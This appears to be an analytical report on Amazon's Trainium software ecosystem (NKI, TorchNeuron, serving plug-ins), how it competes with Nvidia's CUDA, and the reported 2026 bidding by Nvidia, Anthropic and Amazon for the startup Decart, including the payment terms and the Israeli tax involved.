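When an academic group finds a faster way to calculate attention, it usually publishes CUDA code with the paper, because its members and most of its readers use CUDA. Nvidia's customers can try the method the same day, but Trainium's customers have to wait until somebody rewrites the code.

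FlashAttention-2, an improved version of the fused attention kernel described earlier, came out for Nvidia GPUs in 2023. Amazon added an experimental version for Trainium3 to its kernel library in October 2026, according to release notes from AWS (2026). By then Nvidia's users had FlashAttention-4. Amazon's library already had other fused attention kernels. The new kernel covers only the forward pass, which produces a model's output, and training also needs a backward pass.

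Most outside developers, however, work through a few shared projects, such as PyTorch and the serving program vLLM. If those projects run on Trainium, Amazon's customers benefit from the work of developers who have never used the chip, and Amazon doesn't have to win over millions of developers one at a time. This works well for anything written in ordinary PyTorch, but not for hand-written CUDA kernels, where outside developers often add the most speed.

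### From NKI to TorchNeuron

Amazon began with tools for specialists. NKI, its language for writing Trainium kernels, was in beta until 9 April 2026, when Amazon released a stable version (AWS, 2026). The release included an experimental simulator that runs kernels on an ordinary processor, so people can learn NKI without renting a Trainium chip. It also added an experimental megakernel for generating text. The July, August and October releases added another 52 kernels to Amazon's kernel library, nearly all experimental.

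Most researchers never write a kernel, so support for PyTorch affects far more people. Amazon originally provided it through PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to a compiler from Google. PyTorch normally works in eager mode, running each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop after any line and look at the numbers. PyTorch/XLA instead recorded the operations until it reached a marker in the code, then compiled and ran them all together.

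Longer lists give a compiler more to optimize, but researchers found them awkward to work with. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that adding the markers to existing GPU code put off many people who tried it. PyTorch/XLA also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing training among many chips. Anyone switching from CUDA had to relearn how to write a training loop, the part of the program that feeds in data and adjusts the weights.

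On 16 December 2025, AWS (2025) announced that it would replace PyTorch/XLA with native PyTorch support, and that PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version to use PyTorch/XLA. Amazon was also preparing to open its source code, in two phases according to Patel and colleagues. In the first, Amazon would release the new PyTorch software, the NKI compiler, and its libraries of kernels and communication routines. The second would cover the graph compiler, which translates whole models into chip instructions, and Amazon's software for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch.

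Opening the code lets customers diagnose faults themselves and lets outsiders contribute fixes. TorchNeuron, the new PyTorch software, entered public beta on 20 October 2026 under a licence that allows anyone to change and reuse it. Amazon's release notes from July to November do not mention opening the graph compiler.

TorchNeuron uses PyTorch's built-in mechanism for supporting new kinds of hardware. Every table of numbers in a PyTorch program carries a label for the device that holds it, and PyTorch uses that label to find the right code for each operation. TorchNeuron registers "neuron" as a device and supplies the code for it. In the simplest case, a developer changes only one line of a training program, replacing "cuda" with "neuron", as a short example in *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) shows. Code that uses PyTorch's newer device-neutral commands needs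 no change.

Amazon advertises this as "a single configuration change and no rewrite", which is fair for programs that use only standard PyTorch. But if the startup's speech model depends on a package with its own CUDA kernels, someone still has to write replacements in NKI.

The change also doesn't guarantee speed. In eager mode, the software sends operations to the chip one at a time, which leaves the idle gaps that kernel fusion removes. Bshara and colleagues described an "adaptive" eager mode that improves performance, but recommended compiling the model for production, which takes one more line of code. In *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips*, Hundt (2026) described further improvements to the software that runs models on the chip, and a testing process that relies on AI agents.

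Companies that only want to serve a finished language model may not need to work in PyTorch. Amazon released a plug-in for the serving program vLLM in July 2026, another for image and video models in September, and a preview for the rival program SGLang in November. *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* (Biran, 2026) presented such plug-ins as a way to add support for new chips without splitting the serving software into separate versions. The choice of models is still limited. At launch, the vLLM plug-in supported OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Qwen3-VL, while the SGLang announcement listed six models or model families.

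Amazon announced little new software for Trainium at re:Invent 2026. Its *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists chips, the Ergo model and products for AI agents, but nothing for Neuron, Trainium's software. One of the new chips, Trainium3SR, will require more complex software. It pairs Trainium3 with a separate SRAM chip, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Trainium3 processes the prompt and the SRAM chip generates the answer, so the software has to divide every request between two kinds of hardware. Amazon is offering the system in limited preview.

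### What developers report

Before TorchNeuron, some developers had stopped considering Trainium. When Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025, The Edge Singapore noted that the company's chips lacked the deep software libraries that get Nvidia GPUs running quickly. That same week, an anonymous user in the Hacker News discussion *Amazon launches Trainium3* complained that Neuron worked only in setups Amazon had prepared and tended to "fall apart immediately" when customers chose their own packages. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits the faults Chen and Patel found in the old PyTorch support.

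Chen and Patel's engineers tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in October 2026. They called the experience "great" and expected the new software to widen Trainium's use, but they ran into a few bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. Neuron Explorer, the profiler, which traces delays to individual lines of code, already seemed better to them than Nvidia's equivalent. They also praised Amazon for setting aside up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing.

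A month later, Chen and colleagues wrote that software had been a "humongous challenge" for Trainium but no longer was. The two articles, both from SemiAnalysis, conflict less than they seem to, because the November one was mainly about inference, for which Amazon can tune a small set of popular models in advance. Researchers who train new models keep changing the design, and any change may require an operation that nobody has tuned or even tested. Chen and colleagues also thanked Trainium's chief architect and other Amazon engineers for explaining the hardware and checking their experiments, which is more help than most customers will get.

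Amazon is still changing its Neuron software in ways that can break customers' code. Until October 2026, Neuron's compiler capped large whole numbers at the highest possible value when converting them to 8-bit ones, so 130 became 127. Now the value wraps around, and 130 becomes −126. This matches ordinary PyTorch and makes Trainium behave more like other chips, but programs that relied on the cap will produce different results. The same release changed the default number format in one multiplication kernel, which alters its results without raising an error. Amazon also told customers that it would drop PyTorch/XLA for inference in the next release, so companies that had adapted their code to PyTorch/XLA now have to adapt it again.

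Patel and colleagues reported that at launch the software could treat Trainium3's eight cores as separate devices or group them in pairs. Kernel specialists like that control, but most researchers would rather treat the whole chip as one device, as they do with a GPU. Amazon planned to offer this option by mid-2026. The October release notes cover only single cores and pairs, so it is unclear whether the option is available yet.

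### Selling Trainium to outside buyers

Amazon long installed its Trainium chips only in its own data centres and rented out time on them, as Black Belt News Network's *Amazon is powering artificial intelligence with custom Trainium chips* describes. Jassy confirmed plans for outside sales in 2027 on Amazon's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. Xie and colleagues, who reported his remarks, gave no buyers, prices or quantities.

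Xie and colleagues thought Amazon had a strong case because other chip sellers charge large markups. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75%, meaning that 75% of the price is left after the cost of making the product. At that margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. Amazon could sell a chip with the same production cost for $20,000 and keep a 50% margin. The buyer would save $20,000 per chip but would have to use those savings to pay for moving away from CUDA.

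Many customers use Trainium through AWS without knowing much about it, because Amazon runs models on the chips itself and offers them through Bedrock, where a customer sends in text and gets text back. Amazon's engineers also maintain the hardware. According to Fortune, AWS shuts down a chip that shows early signs of trouble and starts another in its place. A company with Trainium servers in its own building has to install and update the software and detect failing chips itself. In October, Amazon released a beta of Neuron Observer, which monitors chips across a cluster and identifies faulty ones.

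Buying Trainium chips is also riskier than renting them. If a model runs badly, a customer who rents can go back to GPUs the next day, having lost a few weeks of work, but a buyer still owns the chips. Companies will probably want proof that their own models run well on Trainium before they order, which gives Amazon a reason to have people who can tune those models quickly.

### What DOS could add

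DOS mainly reduces the work the speech startup must do to make its model fast. TorchNeuron has already made the first step easier, so customers will run into the speed problem sooner. They can now try Trainium in an afternoon, and if the result is half as fast as they expected, they may never come back. Guo Tao, an angel investor and AI specialist, said that DOS would make better use of Amazon's chips and make it easier to move models onto them, but he thought Amazon's software was still clearly behind Nvidia's.

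Decart says DOS cuts the time it takes to tune a model for a new chip from months to a few weeks. If the startup's whole move took three weeks instead of six months, the cost would fall from $1 million to about $115,000. The company that spends $500,000 a year on GPUs would recover that in nine months rather than seven years, which would make switching worthwhile for many more customers. This is the best case for the purchase, but it rests on Decart's own estimate, and DOS would not shorten the parts of the move unrelated to speed.

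Anthropic, Amazon's largest known Trainium customer, may need DOS least. Patel and colleagues reported that it runs its models with its own serving software and writes all of its own NKI kernels. Anthropic could still gain if Decart's engineers improve the compiler or find techniques that its own team has missed. But DOS is most useful to customers without such a team, and each of them buys far less than Anthropic does.

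Amazon's existing engineers are also improving its software quickly without Decart. By AWS's figures, the August version of the vLLM plug-in raised gpt-oss throughput by up to 50%, and the October version increased the larger gpt-oss model's throughput up to 2.5-fold. If both maximum gains applied to the same setup, throughput would have grown 3.75-fold in three months. By the time the deal closes, Amazon may already have made some of the improvements DOS could have brought to popular models.

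Decart's roughly 100 employees also cannot replace a community of developers. If they all worked only on tuning customers' models, with two people spending three weeks on each, they would finish fewer than 900 models a year, and customers would replace many of those within months. Publishing kernels in Amazon's open library would reach more customers and give other developers code to learn from, but it would also reveal techniques that Amazon has just paid billions of dollars for. AI systems that write kernels could also ease the shortage of specialists for both CUDA and Trainium.

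### Other ways around CUDA

Google has a similar problem with its TPUs because it designed their software around its own tools, while most researchers use PyTorch. It has also been working on native PyTorch support, and according to Chen and Patel, Amazon hired the leader of that project to do the same for Trainium. The Hacker News user who criticized Neuron said TPUs had become worthwhile only in the past couple of years, after Google made a huge investment in software. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, TPUs now compete with the GB300 on cost per token. Google's experience suggests that a large company can close much of the gap with its own engineers, but that doing so takes years.

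The startup Modular is trying to replace CUDA altogether. Its programming language, Mojo, lets engineers write one set of kernels for chips from different makers, and its serving program uses these kernels to run PyTorch models. In a September 2025 funding announcement, Modular (2025) said that its software ran 20 to 50% faster than vLLM and SGLang on new chips from Nvidia and from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and that hundreds of thousands of developers used its tools. Modular planned to support more kinds of AI chip but did not name Trainium.

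Modular's software would let a company move between chips more freely than TorchNeuron does, because the kernels move with the model. But the company then has to depend on Modular instead of a chipmaker, and its engineers have to learn another language. DOS requires less work from the customer's engineers, since Decart does the tuning. It also runs on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a customer of an independent Decart could have used it to compare all three, but Amazon has less reason to offer that comparison.

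### Nvidia's response and its ties to Amazon

Nvidia has responded to custom chips partly by selling parts for them. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies build NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the chips in a server, into their own chips. Amazon announced in December 2025 that it would use NVLink Fusion in future hardware (Jander, 2025, *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3*).

Patel and colleagues expected two versions of Trainium4, one with NVLink and one with UALink, a competing standard that several other companies support. They thought the NVLink version might arrive later because it needs an extra component and more testing. They also believed Amazon had negotiated a good price. Nvidia has a reason to offer one, since a data centre full of Trainium chips would still contain Nvidia's connections. However, NVLink only moves data and doesn't make CUDA code run on Trainium.

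Nvidia also keeps releasing faster chips. Chen and colleagues found that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, was still ahead in the tests where Trainium3 did so well on cost. An engineer who spends six months moving a model to Trainium has to consider what Nvidia will be selling when the move is finished.

Competition from custom chips has not yet hurt Nvidia's sales much. *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we've got this'* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue, announced in November 2026, was $115.8 billion, more than analysts expected. Colette Kress was interim chief executive because Nvidia had just announced that Jensen Huang was resigning as chief executive and from the board with immediate effect.

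Jassy commented on Nvidia's troubles on 17 November, six days before Amazon announced the Decart deal. He was speaking at an event held by the news organization Semafor, according to 东方财富网's *亚马逊CEO：英伟达长期以来一直是极其重要的合作伙伴* (2026). Asked whether Amazon might one day not need Nvidia's chips, he said he could not foresee a day when the two companies were no longer partners, according to 陆's *亚马逊CEO谈英伟达风波* (2026). He described Amazon as more of a partner to Nvidia than a competitor, and rejected the idea that Nvidia's difficulties would help Amazon's chips, saying that customers choose based on the strength of the technology.

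Jassy had good reason to be polite about Nvidia, because Amazon cannot replace it as a supplier soon. At re:Invent two weeks later, Matt Garman said that AWS had built "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs", as Haranas reported. He also promised 2 million more over two years, under an agreement that the companies announced in August 2026 and that also covers networking, processors and robotics. As long as most customers' code depends on CUDA, Amazon has to offer Nvidia GPUs or lose those customers to another cloud.

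## How the sale passed from Nvidia and Anthropic to Amazon

Nvidia and then Anthropic negotiated to buy Decart before Amazon did. Anthropic inspected the company but withdrew in September 2026. Amazon agreed in November to pay more than Anthropic had reportedly discussed. None of the companies has published an account of the talks, so the details come from unnamed people, many of them apparently on Decart's side.

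### Why Decart looked for a buyer

Leitersdorf and Shalev once told Calcalist that they wanted Decart to become "Google, Apple or Facebook in the field of AI". By August 2026, they and their investors had concluded that they needed to sell, according to Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026). Decart had struggled to earn stable revenue from its models and kept changing its products. Calcalist's *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk’s SpaceX circling* estimated Decart's revenue at several tens of millions of dollars, growing unevenly because much of it came from projects for chipmakers.

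Decart had raised $300 million in May, so it probably wasn't short of cash. But with sales that small, it would have had trouble raising more at a valuation above May's nearly $4 billion.

### The bids in August

Two Israeli business dailies reported the sale talks on 10 August. Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* put the offers at about $5 billion and reported that one was believed to be from Nvidia. Some of Globes' market sources doubted that anyone intended to buy a company with such low sales.

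Calcalist reported a price of $6 billion to $7 billion. It said that Nvidia had been close to an agreement when another large international company approached Decart, and that the founders decided to pursue a deal with that company. Calcalist could not identify the company. Its industry sources guessed Elon Musk's SpaceX, and it also listed Amazon and the cloud company Nebius as possible bidders.

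Three days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion* (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic was negotiating to buy Decart. Musk called the SpaceX report "fake news". Calcalist's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion* reported that people involved in Decart's negotiations had insisted SpaceX was interested. But a seller benefits from rumours of extra bidders, so SpaceX's interest remains uncertain.

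Later in August, Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal after beating Nvidia* reported a higher price of about $7 billion, mostly in Anthropic shares. The two sides were exchanging advanced drafts and, according to Calcalist, would very likely finish by early September. But the article also put the price roughly 50% above Decart's $4 billion valuation, which would be $6 billion, so Bloomberg's figure is probably more reliable.

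### Conflicting accounts of the Nvidia talks

One account, *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) from the investor website Simply Wall St, said on 14 August that other companies had shown interest "after NVIDIA exited acquisition talks". If that is correct, Nvidia, which already owned part of Decart and knew its technology, had decided against buying it.

The Israeli newspapers reported the opposite. According to Calcalist, Decart halted the talks with Nvidia after receiving Anthropic's offer. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) reported that the founders had rejected a higher offer from Nvidia because they and the shareholders preferred Anthropic's shares ahead of its stock market listing.

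Turning down a higher offer could have made sense. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn*, put Anthropic's valuation at around $965 billion, while both Israeli papers mentioned $2 trillion as a possible valuation at the listing. If Anthropic had paid in shares, $6 billion of them at the lower valuation would have been worth about $12.4 billion at the higher one, assuming it issued no new shares. The shares could also have fallen. Calcalist added that Decart would have become Anthropic's first development centre in Israel.

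Calcalist wrote on 10 August that the Nvidia talks had "collapsed after higher offers emerged", but later that month it believed Nvidia had offered more than Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia raised its offer in response or if a third company had briefly bid the most.

The founders probably broke off the talks. Two newspapers reported this from their own sources, whereas Simply Wall St named no source and may have used "exited" to mean only that the talks were over. But the Israeli accounts most likely came from Decart's founders or investors, who would rather be known for rejecting Nvidia than for losing it. The claim that Nvidia had offered more is weaker, because it would also have helped Decart get a better price from the next buyer.

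### What the bidders stood to gain

Calcalist suggested in September that Nvidia could add DOS to what it offers customers who want more performance from their chips. Owning DOS would also have let Nvidia stop developing the versions that make Google's and Amazon's chips easier to use.

Anthropic needed to serve fast-growing demand for its Claude models. A person familiar with the talks told Doan and colleagues that Decart's software could help Anthropic serve more of that demand with its existing infrastructure. Decart's team would have joined Anthropic to work on inference and performance. Anthropic was also hiring engineers to work on custom chips, as Calcalist reported, and software that runs on several makers' chips would have suited it.

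Dina also saw a financial motive, because investors would examine computing costs most closely when Anthropic listed its shares. Globes thought Decart's world models could also help Anthropic enter robotics, where it was not a leader.

SpaceX had the money for a purchase, having raised $75 billion in its own listing little more than a month before the August reports. It then bought the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion. Calcalist thought SpaceX could use DOS to get more computing from its AI hardware. The same article said Musk had posted "wow" after trying Oasis in 2024 and had stayed in touch with Dean Leitersdorf. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, would have had a similar use for the software, as would Google, which Calcalist named later in August as a possible alternative to Anthropic. No offer from any of these three companies has become public.

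Amazon stood to gain better software for its Trainium chip. It also risked losing the work Decart's engineers were already doing on the chip, because a rival that bought the company could have ended it.

Amazon's ties to Anthropic gave it another reason to buy Decart's technology. *Amazon vill köpa AI-bolaget Anthropic nobbade för 65 miljarder* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, part of it on up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Anthropic may therefore run its models on infrastructure that uses the technology it chose not to buy.

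### Anthropic's withdrawal

On 7 September (8 September in Israel), Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had decided against buying Decart after due diligence, the inspection of a company's accounts, contracts and technology that a buyer makes before committing. The Standard's *Anthropic decides not to pursue acquisition of Decart AI* noted that the news agency Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to Globes, Anthropic might still work with Decart as a customer or an investor.

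Anthropic has never explained its decision publicly. The reasons that have appeared in the press are all unconfirmed.

Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* reports that sources close to Decart were convinced Anthropic liked the technology but wanted the company's centre of operations moved to San Francisco. Anthropic also insisted on transferring a significant part of the staff, and possibly the intellectual property, from Israel to California. The founders preferred to stay in Tel Aviv and refused.

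This would fit the later sale to Amazon, whose chip business was already well established in Israel. But Decart's side had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one in which Anthropic was disappointed by what it found when it inspected the company. The demand would also contradict Calcalist's earlier report that Anthropic would build its first Israeli development centre around Decart.

Another suggested reason is Anthropic's planned listing. Calcalist expected it within two months and pointed out that even Musk had waited until SpaceX was listed before buying Cursor. *בחרו באנתרופיק* (גלעד, 2026) also includes strategic considerations ahead of the listing among the explanations circulating in the industry.

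But Anthropic had confidentially filed its first listing documents in June, so it knew about this problem when the talks began. At $6 billion, the purchase would also have cost only about 0.6% of Anthropic's valuation. The listing could explain the withdrawal if negotiations took longer than planned, but it doesn't explain it very well by itself.

Calcalist also asked whether Anthropic had concluded that Leitersdorf and Shalev wanted the deal for reasons that didn't match its own interests.

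The inspection may have been decisive, because it would have given Anthropic information that outsiders lack, such as Decart's contracts and how fast DOS runs on a particular model. Anthropic writes its own kernels for Trainium, so its engineers could judge the code well and may have found that they already had much of what DOS offered. The company may also have thought it cheaper to pay for the software as a customer. No source confirms either possibility.

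### Nvidia's refusal and the talks with Amazon

i24NEWS reported that Decart then tried to revive the talks with Nvidia, but Nvidia declined. The report gave neither a date nor a reason. Globes had doubted that Nvidia would return, because Nvidia had just completed its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Gilad warned that Decart might now have trouble finding new buyers.

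Amazon's talks became public on 11 October, when The Wall Street Journal reported a price of about $7 billion. The companies took another six weeks to reach an agreement, although Free Press Journal's *Amazon In Talks To Buy Israeli AI Startup Decart* (2026) had reported that they could do so within days if negotiations held and no rival bidder appeared.

Amazon may have started with a lower offer. An undated video caption on the i24NEWS page mentions a possible sale to Amazon for $5.5 billion after Anthropic withdrew. The caption is weak evidence, but if the offer was real, Decart's price fell below Anthropic's $6 billion before recovering.

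Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs led the purchase for Amazon. According to Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026), he grew up in Tarshiha, in northern Israel, studied at the Technion and worked for the chip companies Galileo and Marvell. He co-founded Annapurna in 2011 and sold it to Amazon four years later, so he had once been in a similar position to Decart's founders. Globes described him as the most senior Israeli executive at Amazon.

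Bshara already knew Decart's engineers from their work on Trainium. No public account describes his role in the negotiations, such as whether he proposed the purchase or persuaded the founders to accept it.

On 19 November, Globes expected an agreement within a week and an announcement at re:Invent on 30 November. The companies signed on the night of 22–23 November, and Amazon announced the deal on 23 November.

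| Date in 2026 | Reported step | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Decart considers offers, one believed to be from Nvidia | About $5 billion | Globes |
| 10 August | Founders have turned from Nvidia to another bidder | $6 billion to $7 billion | Calcalist |
| 13 August | Anthropic is in talks | About $6 billion | Doan and colleagues |
| Later in August | Anthropic and Decart exchange advanced drafts | About $7 billion | Calcalist |
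| 7 September | Anthropic has withdrawn | Not applicable | The Standard |
| Date not reported | Nvidia declines to reopen talks | Not reported | i24NEWS |
| 11 October | Amazon is in talks | About $7 billion | Colliander |
| 19 November | Amazon is close to a deal | Over $7 billion | Globes |
| 23 November | Amazon announces the agreement | $7.5 billion | i24NEWS |

### Why the price rose

Amazon's reported price is 25% above the $6 billion Bloomberg reported for Anthropic's bid, but only 7% above Calcalist's figure. Either increase is surprising, since one bidder had left and another had refused to come back.

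The increase may be smaller than it appears. According to Globes, Amazon is paying in cash and shares over several years, and some of the money depends on Decart's team meeting targets. For example, five equal yearly instalments totalling $7.5 billion, starting a year after closing, would be worth about $5.7 billion at closing to sellers who could earn 10% a year on their money. That is less than an immediate payment of $6 billion, and missed targets would lower it further. If Amazon instead promised a fixed number of shares at the start, the delay would cost the sellers less, because the shares could rise in the meantime.

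Anthropic's offer was also in shares, which the sellers expected to gain a lot of value at the listing. They may therefore have valued Anthropic's $6 billion above Amazon's $7.5 billion.

Amazon also had better reasons than Anthropic to pay a high price. It had seen the team's work on Amazon's own chip since 2025, so it took less risk than a buyer with only a few weeks to inspect the company. But that familiarity could also have exposed weaknesses, so it would have raised the price only if Amazon liked what it saw.

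No source reports a rival bid after Anthropic withdrew. Google or SpaceX could still have made an offer in the autumn, and Amazon may have paid extra to prevent that. Decart still had its recent funding, so the founders could wait.

Amazon may have been in more of a hurry. *עסקת הענק שגרמה לאמזון להאיץ את המו"מ עם החברה הישראלית* (גלעד, 2026) reports that its talks with Decart sped up after a huge deal between Nvidia and AMD. Closer ties between the two main GPU makers would make it more urgent for Amazon to improve its own chips and leave it less time to bargain.

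If Amazon is not buying Decart's video models, as Bloomberg's source indicated, the increase is larger than it appears from the headline figures, because Anthropic had discussed buying the whole company.

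## How the $7.5 billion is paid and what happens to the rest of Decart

Decart's founders will have to work at Amazon for five years to collect all their money. Globes reported that Amazon is paying in shares, that the payment depends on meeting targets over five years, and that the founders will receive most of their $4.8 billion in the later years. Amazon has not published the terms, and other outlets describe them differently.

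### Conflicting reports of the terms

On the day of the announcement, Calcalist reported that Amazon would pay in cash and shares, in several payments. Shortly before the signing, according to Faisal's *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart* (2026), the newspaper had reported more than $7 billion in cash, shares and deferred payments, plus extra payments for meeting targets that could raise the total to nearly $7.5 billion. The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL* (2026), a summary of Israeli press reports, also treats $7.5 billion as the maximum. But NEWSru.co.il's *Amazon купила израильский Decart за $7,5 млрд* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper TheMarker, reports $7.5 billion in cash, with retention bonuses from Amazon for the founders and employees expected on top.

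The reports differ most on how much of the $7.5 billion depends on meeting targets. If Globes is right, all of it could. Calcalist earlier put the amount at less than $500 million, or under 7%, though the founders would still have to stay to collect the deferred part.

A mixture of cash and shares seems most likely. Globes reported that Amazon is paying in shares, but its estimate of the founders' tax assumed a deal paid entirely in cash, and it wrote that the founders might choose to take part of the money in Amazon shares.

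### Why Amazon would pay late

Amazon needs Decart's engineers to keep adapting their code to new Trainium chips. Trainium4 is planned for 2027, almost two years after Trainium3. If it arrives on time and later chips keep the same pace, five years would cover Trainium4 and roughly two generations after it.

If Amazon paid everything at closing, the founders could leave soon afterwards. They could not reuse code that Amazon owns, but they would still know how to tune a model for a chip. According to Faisal, Calcalist reported that they had also agreed not to start a competing business. A large payment in the fifth year gives them a reason to keep working, which that agreement does not.

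Targets protect Amazon against a different risk, that DOS turns out to be less useful than Decart says. Buyers often handle such doubts with an earnout, a part of the price that they pay only if the business reaches agreed results. Amazon's targets are not public, and the founders' risk depends heavily on them. The founders would largely control whether they met a target for the speed of certain models on Trainium4, unless the chip came out late. A target for Trainium sales would also depend on Amazon's prices, its supply of chips and Nvidia's products at the time.

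Paying in shares saves Amazon cash and gives the founders a stake in Amazon's success, but the incentive is weak because Amazon is so large that even excellent Trainium software might barely move its share price.

### What the founders risk

If each founder is due $1.6 billion, a third of the $4.8 billion, he might receive 5% after the first year, then 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% in the following years. This schedule is invented, but it fits the report that most of the money comes late. Under it, a founder who left after two years would collect $240 million and give up $1.36 billion. One who left after four years would give up $640 million. It is also unclear what a founder would get if Amazon dismissed him, or whether one founder's departure would affect the other two.

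A fall in Amazon's share price before the founders are paid would hurt them only under some contracts. If Amazon promised a fixed number of shares at signing, a 30% drop would cut each founder's $1.6 billion to $1.12 billion. If Amazon promised a fixed dollar amount for each payment, it would have to give them more shares, and they would bear the risk only after receiving them.

Amazon's shares already trade on a stock exchange, so the founders could normally sell them on receipt. The Anthropic shares they had hoped for would have been hard to sell before Anthropic's listing, but Anthropic might have paid much sooner. Gilad wrote that the gap between the two deals had narrowed, but that they still differed significantly in the timing of payment and the conditions for employees.

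Globes called five years exceptionally long for an acquisition, because buyers generally expect serial entrepreneurs to leave once their contracts allow it. According to Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires*, Google paid the founders of Wiz, an Israeli security company, entirely in cash in March 2026. Google was buying a whole company with an established product, so the value probably depended less on whether four people stayed.

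### Who gets the money

The usual estimates divide the $7.5 billion like this:

| Group | Share | Amount | What that means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three founders | 64% | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion each, if they hold equal stakes |
| Employees | About 6% | $450 million | $4.5 million each for 100 people |
| Investors | About 30% | $2.25 billion | 4.9 times the $456 million Decart raised |

Globes reported the founders' 64% as an industry estimate in August. In November, it repeated the figure and put the founders and employees together at about 70%. גלעד reported that about 100 employees would share around $450 million, an average of $4.5 million each. Individual amounts probably vary widely, since the first engineers at a startup usually get far more shares than recent recruits. The average would be much lower if Decart had the "hundreds of employees" that Globes mentioned, but in August the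 newspaper counted 89 in Israel and 17 in the United States.

Based on a rough calculation from its funding rounds, Decart's investors may own somewhat more than 30% of the company, and the founders or employees somewhat less than estimated. An investor who puts $21 million into a company worth $100 million gets about a fifth of it, and each later round shrinks that stake a little. By this calculation, investors in the four rounds since October 2024 own 30% of Decart if the published valuations exclude the money raised in each round, or 34% if they include it. The small first investment in 2023 would add to either figure.

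Globes' August article also suggests this. Globes expected the main investors to receive more than $2 billion of Anthropic's $6 billion. That is over a third, which leaves almost nothing for employees after the founders' 64%.

The earliest investors would gain the most. On the same calculation, the $21 million invested in October 2024 would now be worth $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, and the $300 million invested in May 2026 would be worth about $520 million to $560 million. Benchmark, Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Zeev Ventures own most of the investors' shares, and the Israeli fund Aleph has a very small stake. Nvidia, an investor since May, should also receive part of the payment, although Amazon is making the purchase to compete with it.

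Decart's investors may not face the same conditions as the founders. Investors who don't work for a company usually want to be paid at closing, except for a sum the buyer temporarily holds back in case of legal claims. If Decart's investors were paid in five yearly instalments, their $2.25 billion would be worth about $1.7 billion at closing, on the same assumptions as in the earlier example.

### How payment for assets reaches shareholders

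The division above best fits a sale of shares, in which the buyer pays every shareholder directly, but Amazon says it is buying technology. In an ordinary asset sale, the buyer pays the company, which settles its debts and taxes before passing the rest to its shareholders. The company can pay a dividend, buy back shares, or close down and distribute whatever it owns. Venture investors often have the right to recover their original investment first, but at this price their proportional share would be worth more.

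Decart could owe a large part of the money in company tax before distributing any of it. Israel's ordinary rate is 23%, although technology companies can qualify for lower ones. If Decart paid 23% on the full $7.5 billion, about $5.8 billion would remain, and the founders' 64% would be $3.7 billion instead of $4.8 billion. The founders would also owe personal tax. The actual amount depends on which Decart company owns the software and where it is registered.

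The founders' five-year conditions are also hard to reconcile with a single payment to Decart. All the shareholders would have a claim to money paid to the company, so Amazon would need separate agreements with the founders to make only their part depend on staying. It could, for example, pay Decart for the technology and grant Amazon shares directly to the people who join. This might explain why TheMarker reported cash plus retention bonuses while Globes reported shares and targets. Faisal wrote that changes to the deal's legal structure had delayed the negotiations, and those changes may have been meant to address this problem. If Amazon pays the founders partly for future work, it would be wrong to divide the $7.5 billion by shareholdings alone.

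### The tax Israel expects

Globes estimates that the founders could owe up to 5.5 billion shekels in tax, or 35% of their $4.8 billion. That rate combines a capital gains tax of up to 30% with a surtax of up to 5%. The bill would be roughly half of what Wiz's four founders paid in total.

Shahaf and Lior estimated that the state would receive about 6 billion shekels from the sale, but warned that the final amount depends on several variables. The two estimates are compatible. If Decart's employees paid the same 35% tax on their $450 million, they would add about half a billion shekels. Foreign funds own most of the investors' shares, so Globes expected the founders to pay most of the tax.

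Payment in shares could delay the tax and change its size. Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer, told Globes in an interview about the Anthropic offer that Israel normally taxes people when they receive shares instead of cash. They can postpone the tax until they sell if the deal meets certain legal conditions and they get the necessary approvals. The tax then depends on the share price when they sell. If a founder received $1.6 billion in Amazon shares and sold them after a 50% rise, tax at 35% would be $840 million instead of $560 million.

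The deal's structure could affect tax revenue even more. Both estimates appear to count the founders' money as profit on their shares, but tax authorities can treat payments that depend on continued work as salary, which is often taxed more heavily. Company tax on the sale of the technology would also bring in revenue that Globes did not count.

### Lucy, Oasis and the remaining company

NEWSru.co.il noted that Amazon's announcement leaves the future of Decart's video models open. If Bloomberg's source is right that Amazon is not buying them, Decart will still own Lucy and Oasis when the deal closes, but will have lost its founders and probably most of the engineers who built them.

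Decart will no longer own DOS, the software that makes its models fast. Both models run on DOS, so Decart would need a licence from Amazon to keep using it. Amazon has some reason to grant one because it offers Decart's video models to its own customers through Bedrock. Amazon could also license the models without buying them.

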